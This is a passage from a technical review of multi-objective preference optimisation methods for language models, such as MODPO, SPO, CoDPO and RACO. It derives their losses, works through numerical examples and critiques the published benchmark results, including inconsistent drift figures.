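SPO and MODPO still start training from different models, SPO from π₁ and MODPO from π₀. For the conflict pair at α = 0.1, the shared loss has a factor of 0.45 at π₁ and 0.10 at π₀. SPO's factor is higher because its model starts 20 units further toward the first objective and has to move further back before the two objectives balance.

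The same substitution works for more than two rounds, with the earlier rounds' rewards as margins. The form of the loss therefore can't explain why SPO often produced all four tokens in the four-token test and MODPO never did. More likely causes are the starting model, the quality of the margins and the settings. SPO's last round also trains on only one objective's pairs, but starts from a model that has already learned to produce the other three tokens.

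### One label per pair

Setting α to 0 gives plain sequential DPO, which is therefore MODPO with equal weights. In Lou and colleagues' tests, the model trained with sequential DPO lost most of its helpfulness. The idealised objective cannot explain this loss, so it must come from differences between actual training and the ideal. The labels are one important difference.

In the earlier example pair, the labelled response is 2 points more helpful and 3 points less harmless. The pair's target d is −10 at w = 0.4, but the MODPO loss on this or any other pair always falls as d grows, whatever the margin. The gradient can therefore be tiny, but it never pushes the model against the pair's label. The same is true of SPO's loss and d₂.

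The reversal in the theory comes from repeated labels. Suppose many labellers compare these two responses on helpfulness, and a share p of them prefer the first. The average push on d is then proportional to

p − σ( [βd − (1 − w) · m] / w )

A helpfulness gap of 2 gives p = 0.88. At the start of training the sigmoid is 0.99, so the average push is about −0.11 and d falls until it reaches exactly −10. Nearly all of the downward push comes from the 12% of labels that contradict the majority, because each of them has a factor of 0.99, while each majority label has a factor of 0.01.

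When a pair has only one label, p is 1 and the push is always upwards, because there are no minority labels to reverse it.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), Azar, Rowland and colleagues had already identified the underlying weakness in DPO. If one response always beats another, its reward advantage is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero however large β is, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the model. They point out that this also happens when the true preference is not absolute. If people prefer one response 80% of the time but the dataset holds only one comparison, the winner of that comparison has an observed win rate of 100%.

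Their alternative, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), replaces the classification loss with a squared one:

L_IPO = (d − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and a pair whose d has risen above 5 pulls it back down. A squared loss with a margin in its target could go further and give a conflict pair a negative target, in which case the pair itself would push towards the response its label rejects. Neither MODPO nor SPO does this.

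MODPO with the randomly labelled dummy dataset comes closest, because the average update can then either raise or lower d. Zhou and colleagues note that the resulting loss is a variant of methods that fit differences in reward by regression. For an individual pair, the update can go both ways only if the label is redrawn each time the pair appears. A label drawn once and kept always pushes d in the same direction, as a human label does.

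### Reversal through other pairs

Models trained with MODPO become more harmless as w falls, even with one label per pair, so something must push d down on conflict pairs. Generalisation from other pairs does this, and a toy model shows how it can happen.

Suppose a model's gap on any pair is d = a · h + b · s, where h and s are the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness between the two responses, and the parameters a and b start at zero. Pair A is the conflict pair, with h = 2 and s = −3. In pair B, the preferred response is slightly more helpful and much more harmless, with h = 0.5 and s = 3. Both pairs are labeled by helpfulness.

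Under DPO, both factors are 0.5 at the start. The first step changes a and b in proportion to 1.25 and 0, because the two pairs' effects on b cancel. The gap on pair A rises. Under MODPO at w = 0.4, pair A has a factor of 0.01 and pair B a factor of 0.99, so a and b change in proportion to 0.52 and 2.93. The model has mostly learned to prefer harmless responses, and the gap on pair A falls, even though pair A itself pushes it up slightly.

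This reversal is temporary. When a is large enough, the model satisfies both labels, and the loss keeps falling as a grows. Long enough training would therefore bring the gap on pair A back above zero. With fixed labels and a model flexible enough to fit them all, the balance between the objectives depends partly on when training stops. Real models are far more complicated, but a large network can also memorise the labels in a small dataset.

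The published fronts are not a direct test of this. Zhou and colleagues evaluated their models every tenth of an epoch and left out results that did not lie on a front. The comparison between methods is fair because they did this for all of them, but the curves include favourable stopping points. Someone who trains one model for a fixed number of epochs may do worse.

### Why plain sequential DPO can still forget

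The same reasoning explains how a method with an equal-weight target can lose its first objective. In theory, the second round adds a finite amount to the shift from the first round. Suppose the first round moved a pair 20 units towards the helpful response, and the true harmlessness gap is 3 points in favour of the safe one. With β at 0.1, the second round should move the pair 30 units the other way, leaving it 10 units on the safe side. But at that point a single harmlessness label still has a factor of 0.05, so training moves the pair past the target. None of the second round's labels concern helpfulness, so nothing in that round moves the pair back.

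The first round can overshoot in the same way, but the second comes last.

Another problem is that the loss depends only on the two responses in each pair. The ideal second-round model changes the probability of every possible response in line with its harmlessness reward, and the KL penalty covers all of them. If training makes a third response, such as a short apology, much more common, the loss does not measure that increase. Neither SPO's offset nor MODPO's margin addresses this, since both depend on the same two responses.

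By the fixed-label argument, SPO can only slow learning on conflict pairs. This fits the earlier explanation that SPO had a large effect in the refusal test because d₁ was strongly negative on the altered pairs.

### What each method needs

Because the two losses are so similar, the choice between them often depends on the available data and how many models a developer wants. In the table, n is the number of objectives and K is the number of balances between the objectives.

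| | MODPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | For one objective | For every objective |
| Reward models | One per remaining objective; a DPO-trained model or a rule will do | None, since earlier rounds supply the rewards |
| Training runs | Up to n − 1 margin models, then K runs | 1 + K(n − 1) |
| Stored for each pair | Reference log-probabilities and the other objectives' scores | Log-probabilities under every earlier model |
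| Choice of order | Which objective's pairs to train on | The full sequence, which also affects the weights |
| Possible weights | Any w above 0 | At a fixed β, no objective outweighs an earlier one |

With two objectives and six balances, both methods need seven runs. With four objectives and the same six balances, MODPO needs nine and SPO nineteen, if every change in α applies from the second round onwards. Once the margin models exist, MODPO's remaining runs can be done in parallel, whereas each SPO round can start only after the previous one finishes. To train a single model on four sets of preference labels, both methods need four runs, and SPO does not require choosing explicit weights.

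If one objective exists only as a rule or a classifier, MODPO can use its scores directly. SPO would first need those scores converted into preference pairs, which discards the size of each score difference.

If each objective has its own dataset, SPO cannot reuse its stored log-probabilities. Every earlier model must process every new dataset, so the fourth round needs eight log-probabilities per pair from four frozen models. MODPO's margin models likewise must score pairs from a dataset they were not trained on.

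On stability, Zhou and colleagues found that training accuracy followed similar curves under MODPO and DPO. This is expected at moderate weights, since both losses classify the same labels.

### Both methods on Llama 3 and Mistral

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by researchers outside the teams that developed MODPO and SPO. As in the OrthAlign experiments, they trained Llama 3 and Mistral 7B for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, and used the same benchmarks.

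It is not a second measurement, at least for Llama 3. The results there for DPO, MODPO, SPO, DPO soups and OrthAlign match those that Lin and colleagues had published in *OrthAlign*, to the first decimal place. The two papers also share two authors, so the figures almost certainly come from the same runs. The results for Mistral, in percent, were:

| Method | Harmless (UltraFeedback) | Helpful | Truthful | Harmless (HelpSteer2) | Helpful | Truthful |
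|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO baseline | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| MODPO | 58.1 | 73.4 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| SPO | 68.1 | 75.5 | 61.6 | 84.0 | 65.2 | 56.3 |
| MORA | 99.2 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 82.1 | 66.0 |

With Mistral, SPO's average is more than 4 points higher than MODPO's on both datasets. With Llama 3, the two methods tie on UltraFeedback, and MODPO leads by 2 points on HelpSteer2. Across both models and both datasets, each method is ahead on six of the twelve individual scores. Neither is consistently better, which is unsurprising because their losses are so similar.

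The settings make it hard to conclude more. Huang and colleagues call SPO a variant of MODPO and say they weighted every objective equally, but SPO's published loss has α instead of such weights. By the identity above, equal weights in a two-round run would mean α = 0, which is plain sequential DPO. If they instead trained with an equal-weight MODPO margin, using a model already trained on the first objective as both the starting point and the reference, the first objective would count twice and the ideal balance would be 3 to 1. They also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of Lou and colleagues. With fixed labels, larger steps move the model further past its targets in the same number of epochs.

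Huang and colleagues also tested MODPO, but not SPO, with harmlessness and helpfulness data trained on together. With Llama 3, MODPO scored 69.4% for harmlessness and 75.0% for helpfulness, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for plain DPO on the mixed data and 60.4% and 67.3% for DPO soups. MODPO's improvement over both simpler methods is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' original synthetic results.

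Their own method, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), changes the pairs and leaves the DPO loss alone. They argue that the conflict originates in the prompts, because a request that is purely harmful leaves little room for an answer that is both safe and helpful. When they sampled answers to such requests, over 30% received the lowest score for helpfulness, and sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 didn't raise the ceiling. MORA proceeds as follows:

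1. Find safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is below 3.5 out of 5.
2. Have a language model merge each one with an unrelated harmless request, in four different versions.
3. Sample eight answers to each version, label each answer safe or unsafe with a classifier, and score it with a reward model.
4. Discard versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe, and keep the one with the largest gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one. Those two answers become the preference pair.

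A good answer to a merged prompt helps with the harmless part and declines the rest. In the resulting pairs, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. The selection also favours pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response much higher. The two objectives should therefore rarely conflict, so a margin would have little to correct.

MORA's high scores come from new data, so they are weak evidence about the loss functions. Huang and colleagues replaced the safety data with 5,856 merged examples for MORA alone and do not report results for MODPO or SPO trained on the same pairs. Llama Guard 3 sorted safe from unsafe answers during data generation and also scored the final models for harmlessness, which probably favours MORA.

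A preliminary experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence about forgetting. Huang and colleagues built pairs from sampled answers to ordinary, unmerged prompts and trained Llama 3 on them with DPO, either one objective after the other or both at once. Harmlessness was above 97% either way. The helpfulness win rate was 53% to 54% with joint training but only 34% to 46% with sequential training, below the model's 50% before preference training. These pairs contained no hand-inserted stock refusal, so plain sequential DPO can lose helpfulness even without one.

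### Different baselines under the name MODPO

A reader comparing results across papers also has to check which method the name MODPO refers to in each one. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a separate model that rewrites another model's answers to suit chosen objectives. One of the paper's baselines for Llama 2 7B is called MODPO. On three objectives from the Helpful and Harmless data, this baseline won an average of 69.0% of comparisons with the dataset's own responses, against 80.8% for the 7B version of MetaAligner.

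That baseline is a different algorithm. Yang and colleagues implemented controllable DPO, which puts the desired score for each objective into the prompt and trains with the ordinary DPO loss, without a margin term. To choose the preferred response in each pair, they penalise each response for its distance from the desired scores and add up the penalties with equal weights. They set every desired score to its maximum, so the response with the higher total score is always preferred.

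Controllable DPO and MODPO train towards different responses in a conflict pair where one response is 2 points more helpful and 3 points less harmless than the other. The more helpful response has a total 1 point lower, so controllable DPO labels the more harmless response as preferred and trains towards it with a starting factor of 0.50. MODPO at w = 0.5 keeps the helpfulness label and trains towards the more helpful response with a factor of 0.05. The MetaAligner results and the 406 GPU hours of training listed under MODPO's name are therefore evidence about DPO on a summed label.

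Other substitutions are harder to notice. Agnihotri and colleagues used labels from a weighted sum in place of MODPO in their toy problem, and Saha and colleagues kept the margin but dropped the division by w. Even with the original loss and equal weights, results vary with the setup. MODPO's harmlessness score for Llama 3 with UltraFeedback was 49.5% in Lin and colleagues' two-objective test and 69.4% in Huang and colleagues' joint-training test. That difference is larger than most of the differences between methods.

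## Explicit weights on losses, pairs and gradients

In MODPO and SPO, an offset inside the sigmoid indirectly changes how much each pair counts. Other methods set weights directly. DPO loss weighting multiplies each objective's whole loss by a fixed number, CoDPO weights the loss on individual pairs, and RACO and MGDA-Decoupled choose new weights for the objectives' gradients at every training step.

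### Loss weighting averages probabilities

Take two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and let d be the log-ratio gap of A over B. Suppose a share P₁ of labellers prefer A on the first objective, which has weight w, and a share P₂ prefer it on the second. The average weighted loss is

w · [−P₁ log σ(βd) − (1 − P₁) log σ(−βd)] + (1 − w) · [−P₂ log σ(βd) − (1 − P₂) log σ(−βd)]

Collecting terms turns this into an ordinary DPO loss with a single preference probability, and it is lowest when

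σ(βd) = w · P₁ + (1 − w) · P₂

DPO loss weighting therefore averages preference probabilities, whereas MODPO averages rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap on an objective is log[P / (1 − P)], so the MODPO target is

βd = w · log[P₁ / (1 − P₁)] + (1 − w) · log[P₂ / (1 − P₂)]

Suppose 95% of labellers find A more harmless and 20% find it more helpful. At equal weights, loss weighting aims for a preference probability of 0.575. The reward gaps are 2.94 and −1.39, which average 0.78, so MODPO aims for 0.685. The difference grows when one preference is nearly unanimous:

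| Prefer A on harmlessness | Prefer A on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Loss weighting target | MODPO target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.685 |
| 99.9% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.940 |
| 99.9% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.440 | 0.751 |

In the last row, the two methods favour different responses. With two objectives, this can happen at any weighting except an equal one. Loss weighting works like a vote in which 30% of the voters judge by harmlessness and 70% by helpfulness, and a voter who finds B extremely dangerous still has only one vote. MODPO takes the size of the gap into account, which seems better when some harms are much worse than others. But large gaps are hard to estimate, since telling a 99% preference from a 99.9% one takes many labels, and an error there moves MODPO's target much further than loss weighting's.

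With a single label per objective, P₁ and P₂ are each 0 or 1. On a conflict pair the target becomes σ(βd) = w, or βd = log[w / (1 − w)]. At w = 0.8 and β = 0.1, d should settle at about 14. MODPO has no such finite target on a single fixed label. At equal weights the target is d = 0, so the pair keeps the model at the reference model's preference between the two responses, and everything else the model learns comes from pairs on which the objectives agree.

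This analysis applies only to pairs labeled for both objectives. If each objective has its own prompts, no pair has two labels to average, and the objectives affect each other only through the model's shared parameters. Averaging probabilities also does not generally produce a Bradley-Terry model, so with three or more responses to a prompt, the model may be unable to match every pair's target at once.

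### Down-weighting conflict pairs

A developer can also train on one objective's labels and reduce the influence of pairs that conflict with another objective. The simplest way is to delete those pairs, which is called hard filtering. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints*, proposed a gentler method for text-to-video models, called PSDPO (Physical and Semantic DPO). Their labels record which of two videos obeys the laws of physics better, and a separate score s measures how well each video matches the prompt. In one pair, the video with the better motion shows a whole lemon, although the prompt asked for a slice. The physics label and the prompt-matching score conflicted in about 51.5% of their pairs.

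Let Δs be the preferred video's score minus the rejected one's. PSDPO multiplies the DPO loss on the pair by

1 if Δs ≥ 0, and exp(Δs / τ) if Δs < 0

Meng and colleagues recommend setting τ to 0.02. At that value, a pair with a Δs of −0.01 keeps 61% of its weight and one with −0.05 keeps 8%. They prove that the conflict pairs' contribution to the gradient is at most their average weight times the largest possible gradient. This bound approaches zero as τ does, and the method becomes hard filtering. The bound does not determine the best τ, so the developer still has to choose one.

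*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) introduces CoDPO (Conflict-aware DPO), which uses the same form of weighting but calculates its strength from the dataset. It also proposes a test for whether a dataset needs weighting. (Liu is an author of both papers.) Each response has a cost c that represents the second objective, such as its length or whether its answer is wrong. In a conflict pair, the preferred response has the higher cost.

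### Pressure, repair and the diagnostic ρ

On a conflict pair, DPO favours the response with the higher cost, so training should push the model's average cost up. Liu and Yan call this effect "pressure". On a matching pair, DPO favours the lower-cost response and pushes the average cost down, which they call "repair". If pressure exceeds repair, the average cost rises, which they call "drift".

Each pair's effect is the product of three quantities:

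- the strength of the DPO update, which is the same for every pair at the start of training because d is 0
- the cost gap Δc, the cost of the preferred response minus the cost of the rejected one
- the amount by which learning the pair changes the model's average cost, per unit of Δc

The last quantity depends on the model's gradients. Liu and Yan assume that it is about the same for conflict and matching pairs. It then cancels when repair is divided by pressure, which leaves a ratio that needs only the data:

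ρ = (total cost decrease over matching pairs) / (total cost increase over conflict pairs)

Plain DPO is enough if ρ is at least 1, because the dataset should then correct itself. Otherwise, the conflict pairs need less weight.

Suppose a dataset has ten pairs labelled for helpfulness, and the cost is length in words. In six pairs the preferred response is longer, by 20, 20, 50, 50, 80 and 80 words. In each of the other four, it is 45 words shorter. The pressure is 300 words and the repair is 180, so ρ is 0.6, and plain DPO should lengthen the model's answers. If the preferred response in those four pairs were 90 words shorter instead, ρ would be 1.2 and no weighting would be needed, although 60% of the pairs would still conflict.

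The cancellation depends on a strong assumption. The model's average cost is taken over every response it might write, but each pair contains only two. Learning to prefer a long answer in one pair may not lengthen the model's other answers by as much as learning to prefer a short one shortens them.

### Setting the weights and the margin

When ρ is below 1, CoDPO gives each conflict pair the weight

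exp(−(|Δs| / τ)^p)

where s is a score that falls as the cost rises. At p = 1 this is PSDPO's formula. Liu and Yan use p = 8, which makes the curve close to a cut-off: a conflict half the size of τ keeps almost all of its weight, and one 1.5 times the size of τ keeps almost none. They then search for the τ at which the average weight of the conflict pairs equals ρ.

In the ten-pair example, the average weight has to be 0.6, which gives a τ of about 60 words. The conflict pairs with gaps of 20, 50 and 80 words get weights of about 1, 0.8 and 0. The pressure falls from 300 words to 120, well below the repair of 180, because the largest conflicts lose the most weight. PSDPO's curve with the same average weight would give a pressure of about 156 words.

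The balance shifts once training starts, because the DPO updates no longer have the same strength on every pair. CoDPO therefore adds an adjustable margin. With v for the pair's weight, its full loss on one pair is

L_CoDPO = −v · log σ(βd + βλΔc)

A positive Δc weakens the update on a conflict pair, and a negative Δc strengthens it on a matching pair. The margin has the same form as MODPO's. If the second objective's reward is −c and every v is 1, this loss is identical to MODPO's with w = 1/(1 + βλ) and a KL coefficient of β/(1 + βλ).

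The difference is that the algorithm sets λ. Its upper limit is the value that cancels the initial drift without any pair weights, to a first approximation:

λ_max = 2 · average Δc / (β · average Δc²)

or zero if the average Δc is negative. CoDPO starts λ at a tenth of this limit. Every 500 steps it estimates the average cost on the training pairs from the probabilities the model gives to the two responses. If the estimate has risen since the last check, λ goes up by another tenth of the limit, and otherwise it stays where it is. In the example, the limit for βλ is about 0.009 per word. At that value, the starting factor is about 0.33 on an 80-word conflict pair and 0.60 on a matching pair, compared with 0.50 for both in DPO.

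### Drift on six datasets

Liu and Yan tested ρ on six datasets, mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They trained models with average conflict weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, then estimated the weight at which drift would be zero.

| Dataset | Preference label | Cost | Conflict rate | ρ | Weight with zero drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Length | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
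| GSM8K | Detail of explanation | Wrong answer | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ARC | Reward-model score | Wrong answer | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Math-Calc | Density of calculations | Wrong answer | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| TL;DR | Human preference | Length | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Based on safety score | 2.5% | at least 1 | none |

On the first five datasets, drift rose steadily with the conflict weight, from negative at 0 to positive at 1. On PKU-SafeRLHF, drift was negligible at every weight. The diagnostic therefore correctly separated the five datasets that needed weighting from the one that didn't. It was less accurate as a guide to how much weighting to apply. On four of those five datasets, ρ was higher than the weight at which drift was zero, so using ρ would not downweight the conflict pairs enough.

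These datasets also can't show that ρ is better than counting conflicts. Every dataset with a conflict rate above 50% had a ρ below 1, and the only one with a ρ above 1 had almost no conflicts. Intervening whenever most pairs conflict would have been right all six times. A better test would use a dataset with many small conflicts and a few large agreements, like the second version of the ten-pair example.

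The same experiment measured how much preference learning is lost with hard filtering, which sets the conflict weight to 0. Liu and Yan measured preference learning by P(chosen), the average probability that the model assigns to the preferred response when the only options are the two in the pair. On HelpSteer2, DPO raised P(chosen) from 0.454 to 0.566, while hard filtering raised it only to 0.489. Across HelpSteer2, GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc, filtering kept between 7% and 41% of DPO's gain, and on TL;DR the model trained with filtering scored below the untrained one. An average conflict weight of 0.3 kept 70% to 81% of the gain on all five datasets.

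Filtering scores lower partly because P(chosen) includes the conflict pairs, where a model that has learned to keep costs low should often disagree with the label. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned little about helpfulness.

### CoDPO against MODPO and other methods

Liu and Yan compared CoDPO with MODPO, rewarded soups and three constrained methods on four datasets. Of the constrained methods, SafeDPO and PD-DPO (primal-dual DPO) enforce a limit on expected cost, while C2-DPO (constrained controlled DPO) limits the update itself. The table shows results for two of the datasets, with drift measured in characters on HelpSteer2 and as the probability of a wrong answer on GSM8K.

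| Method | HelpSteer2 drift | HelpSteer2 P(chosen) | GSM8K drift | GSM8K P(chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | n/a | 0.454 | n/a | 0.351 |
| DPO | +59 | 0.566 | +0.129 | 0.453 |
| SafeDPO | −132 | 0.437 | −0.353 | 0.284 |
| PD-DPO | −128 | 0.452 | −0.360 | 0.289 |
| C2-DPO | about 0 | 0.457 | +0.004 | 0.353 |
| MODPO | −74 | 0.502 | −0.180 | 0.365 |
| Rewarded soups | +3 | 0.509 | +0.018 | 0.406 |
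| CoDPO | +18.7 | 0.640 | +0.082 | 0.551 |

CoDPO had the highest P(chosen) in this table on every dataset. It drifted less than DPO but more than the other five methods. SafeDPO and PD-DPO lowered costs far below their starting level, as they are designed to, so their low P(chosen) is not really a failure.

The comparison with MODPO depends on the constraint weight. At 0.5 or less, MODPO reached a higher P(chosen) than CoDPO, with about 1.5 to 5 times as much drift. Liu and Yan say that the models in their table use the weight with the smallest drift in either direction, which was 1.0. Those models have 2.2 to 4 times CoDPO's drift, though, so a model with only 1.5 times as much must have drifted less on at least one dataset. A constraint weight of 1.0 would also make the original MODPO loss undefined, because it leaves no weight for the labelled objective, so their version probably uses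 a different formula.

In theory, CoDPO's pair weights alone should be enough to prevent drift at the start of training, but in experiments they removed only 66% of DPO's drift on HelpSteer2, 19% on GSM8K, 11% on ARC and 4% on Math-Calc. Adding the adjustable margin raised these figures to 68%, 36%, 16% and 7%. Liu and Yan attribute the remaining drift to the changing balance during training. They measured this change only on HelpSteer2, where ρ fell from 0.71 to 0.60 when recalculated during DPO training.

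The pair weights reduced drift on HelpSteer2 with three other base models, and with three other preference losses, including IPO. With Qwen3-8B, for example, drift fell from +34 characters to almost zero. These results are better evidence that down-weighting conflict pairs reduces drift than that ρ down-weights them by the right amount.

### Problems with the CoDPO measurements

The size of the benefit is uncertain because Liu and Yan report two different values for DPO's drift. On HelpSteer2 it is +20 characters in the experiment that varied the conflict weight and +59 in the comparison with other methods. The same thing happens on the other three datasets:

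| Dataset | DPO drift when varying the weight | DPO drift in the comparison | CoDPO drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +20 | +59 | +18.7 |
| GSM8K | +0.059 | +0.129 | +0.082 |
| ARC | +0.019 | +0.055 | +0.046 |
| Math-Calc | +0.026 | +0.071 | +0.066 |

The main text does not explain the difference. DPO's P(chosen) is identical to three decimal places in both experiments on all four datasets. Since drift and P(chosen) come from the same probabilities, one model scored on one set of pairs could not produce both drift values. A second training run would explain the change in drift, but then it would be surprising for P(chosen) to match on all four datasets.

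CoDPO removes 68% of the drift on HelpSteer2 when compared with the higher value, but about 6% when compared with the lower one. With the lower value, it also drifts more than DPO on the other three datasets. I would not rely on the reported reductions until the discrepancy between the two values is resolved.

CoDPO's high P(chosen) is also puzzling. When Liu and Yan varied the conflict weight on HelpSteer2, a weight of 0.7 gave a P(chosen) of 0.560, slightly below DPO's. CoDPO's average weight on that dataset is almost the same, yet it scores 0.640. The shape of the weighting curve doesn't explain the difference, because P(chosen) stayed between 0.640 and 0.644 when they varied p.

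A more general problem is that both measures use the likelihoods of two given responses instead of answers the model writes. DPO trains the log-ratio gap, which compares the model with the reference model, so a response can gain a lot of probability and still be the less likely of the two. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that after DPO, the order of two responses by likelihood matches their order by implicit reward only about half the time. Liu and Yan's figures show the same mismatch. During DPO training on HelpSteer2, σ(βd) reached about 0.95, so the implicit reward fitted the labels closely, but P(chosen) was only 0.566.

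Likelihood also depends on length, since each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response. Without a correction for length, P(chosen) partly measures whether labellers preferred the shorter response. This is a particular concern on HelpSteer2 and TL;DR, where length is also the cost.

One test used generated answers, with JudgeLM-13B judging CoDPO's against each other method's on all 7,220 HelpSteer2 prompts. CoDPO beat MODPO by 52.2% to 7.7%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4o also preferred CoDPO to MODPO, by 44.9% to 3.9%. Against DPO, 75.5% of comparisons were ties, so lower drift did not come with visibly worse answers. But CoDPO also tied with C2-DPO on 76.6% of prompts and won only 12.7% to 10.7%, so its much higher P(chosen), 0.640 against 0.457, apparently made little difference to the answers.

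### Combining gradients at each step

Loss weighting fixes the weights, so each training step follows the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. If the gradients differ enough in direction, the step can reduce one loss while increasing the other, even when another direction would reduce both.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its two losses have gradients g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). With equal weights, the average gradient g₀ is (1.5, 1). A small step against any vector reduces each loss in proportion to the vector's dot product with that loss's gradient. For g₀ the dot products are 7 and −0.5, so the first loss falls and the second rises. A step against (0, 1) would reduce both losses equally, because both dot products are 1.

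MGDA (the multiple gradient descent algorithm) finds that direction by picking the shortest weighted average of the gradients, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. In the example, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If the shortest average is not zero, stepping against it reduces every loss to first order. If it is zero, no direction reduces all the losses at once, and the model is at a Pareto-critical point. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-critical, but the converse does not always hold.

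MGDA does not let the developer choose the balance between objectives. RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives) does, by starting from the weighted gradient and correcting it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, build on an earlier method called CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent). Each step of RACO works as follows:

1. Compute the DPO gradient for each objective and their weighted sum g₀.
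2. Find a mixture of the gradients, p₁g₁ + p₂g₂, that corrects g₀ in favour of the objective that would otherwise improve least.
3. Reduce any p that exceeds its objective's weight w to that weight.
4. Add to g₀ a vector that points along the mixture and is s times as long as g₀, where s is a setting between 0 and 1. Update the model with the result.

When s is 0.4 in the example, the mixture is g₂ alone, and the corrected vector is about (0.99, 1.51). Its dot products with the two gradients are 5.5 and 0.5, so both losses fall, and the first still falls much faster than under MGDA.

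Chen and colleagues add step 3, the clipping, to CAGrad. It matters when the weighted gradient serves a low-weight objective poorly. In their example with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, CAGrad gives the first objective 69% of the mixture, and the correction points partly against the weighted gradient. Clipping reduces that share to 5%, and the correction then points in almost the same direction as the weighted gradient.

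### What the convergence proof covers

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a small enough fixed step size, any point to which RACO converges is a critical point of

L_w = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂

and is also Pareto-critical for the separate losses. Over T steps, the smallest squared gradient of L_w is at most 2L_w(θ₀) / [η(1 − s²)T], where θ₀ is the starting model and η is the step size.

But L_w is the loss that DPO loss weighting minimises. RACO therefore has the same kind of endpoint, and on a conflict pair with one label per objective, its ideal target is again σ(βd) = w. At s = 0 the theorem describes loss weighting and gives a slightly better bound. The theorem shows that the correction does not prevent convergence, but it gives no reason to expect a better final model. Any advantage has to come from the optimisation path, for example by reaching a different critical point or making better progress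 in a limited number of steps.

A second theorem covers two objectives and compares RACO with unclipped CAGrad. It shows that clipping guarantees at least as large a decrease in L_w at each step. It does not make the same comparison with loss weighting, and in the example with weights of 0.05 and 0.95 the results were mixed:

| Method | L_w at the start | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
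| Loss weighting | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The two objectives conflict on every pair here, so the formula for the target gives a minimum L_w of about 0.199. After 100 steps, loss weighting had practically reached this minimum, but RACO had not.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their theory. The proof assumes gradients computed on the whole dataset, but training uses small batches. It also covers only the losses on a fixed set of pairs, so it does not guarantee a good balance on new prompts.

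### RACO against loss weighting

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with loss weighting and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward models. On Reddit summaries, the objectives were brevity and human-judged quality, which conflicted on 60% of the 92,858 pairs. At unequal weights, loss weighting and AMoPO generally improved the objective with more weight at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. Across five weightings, RACO had the best Pareto front with both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

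This test also scored existing responses by likelihood, using 2,000 held-out pairs. The score for each objective was the average of σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)). On a conflict pair, the two objectives rank the responses in opposite order, so their scores add up to 1 for any model. One model can therefore beat another on both objectives only by doing better on the pairs where the objectives agree. The result suggests that RACO learned those pairs better, not that it resolved the conflicts.

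Two other tests used generated answers. In the first, judge models scored summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts for quality and for faithfulness to the original post. RACO again had the better Pareto front, especially at unequal weights. In the second, on BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with each baseline's for four small models, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates of 53% to 77%. At equal weights it won five of eight, and at 0.2 its win rates fell as low as 43%.

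Chen and colleagues expected weaker results at low helpfulness weights, because RACO keeps more helpfulness there while the judge mostly rewards harmlessness. The BeaverTails percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 83 questions, the number in SACPO's safety test. If the test set was that small, many of the smaller leads could be due to chance. RACO also has a correction strength s, which loss weighting lacks and which was tuned separately for different model families, from 0.4 to 0.8.

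RACO's main experiments did not include MODPO's margin loss, so it is still unclear whether RACO improves on MODPO. Chen and colleagues describe loss weighting as a MODPO baseline. MODPO trains its reward models once and reuses them at every weight, although they say that it needs separate ones for different weights.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, adapt MGDA so that it gives more weight to objectives that still have far to go. Plain MGDA favours objectives with small gradients, which may be small only because the model has already learned them. MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its current loss before choosing the coefficients:

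choose a₁, …, aₙ ≥ 0, adding up to 1, to minimise ‖Σ aᵢ · gᵢ / Lᵢ‖

It then applies these coefficients to the original gradients, so the update is Σ aᵢgᵢ. An objective with a high loss and a small gradient gets a large coefficient, since it is probably far from its optimum. This calculation suits DPO losses because they all start at the same value and have the same scale.

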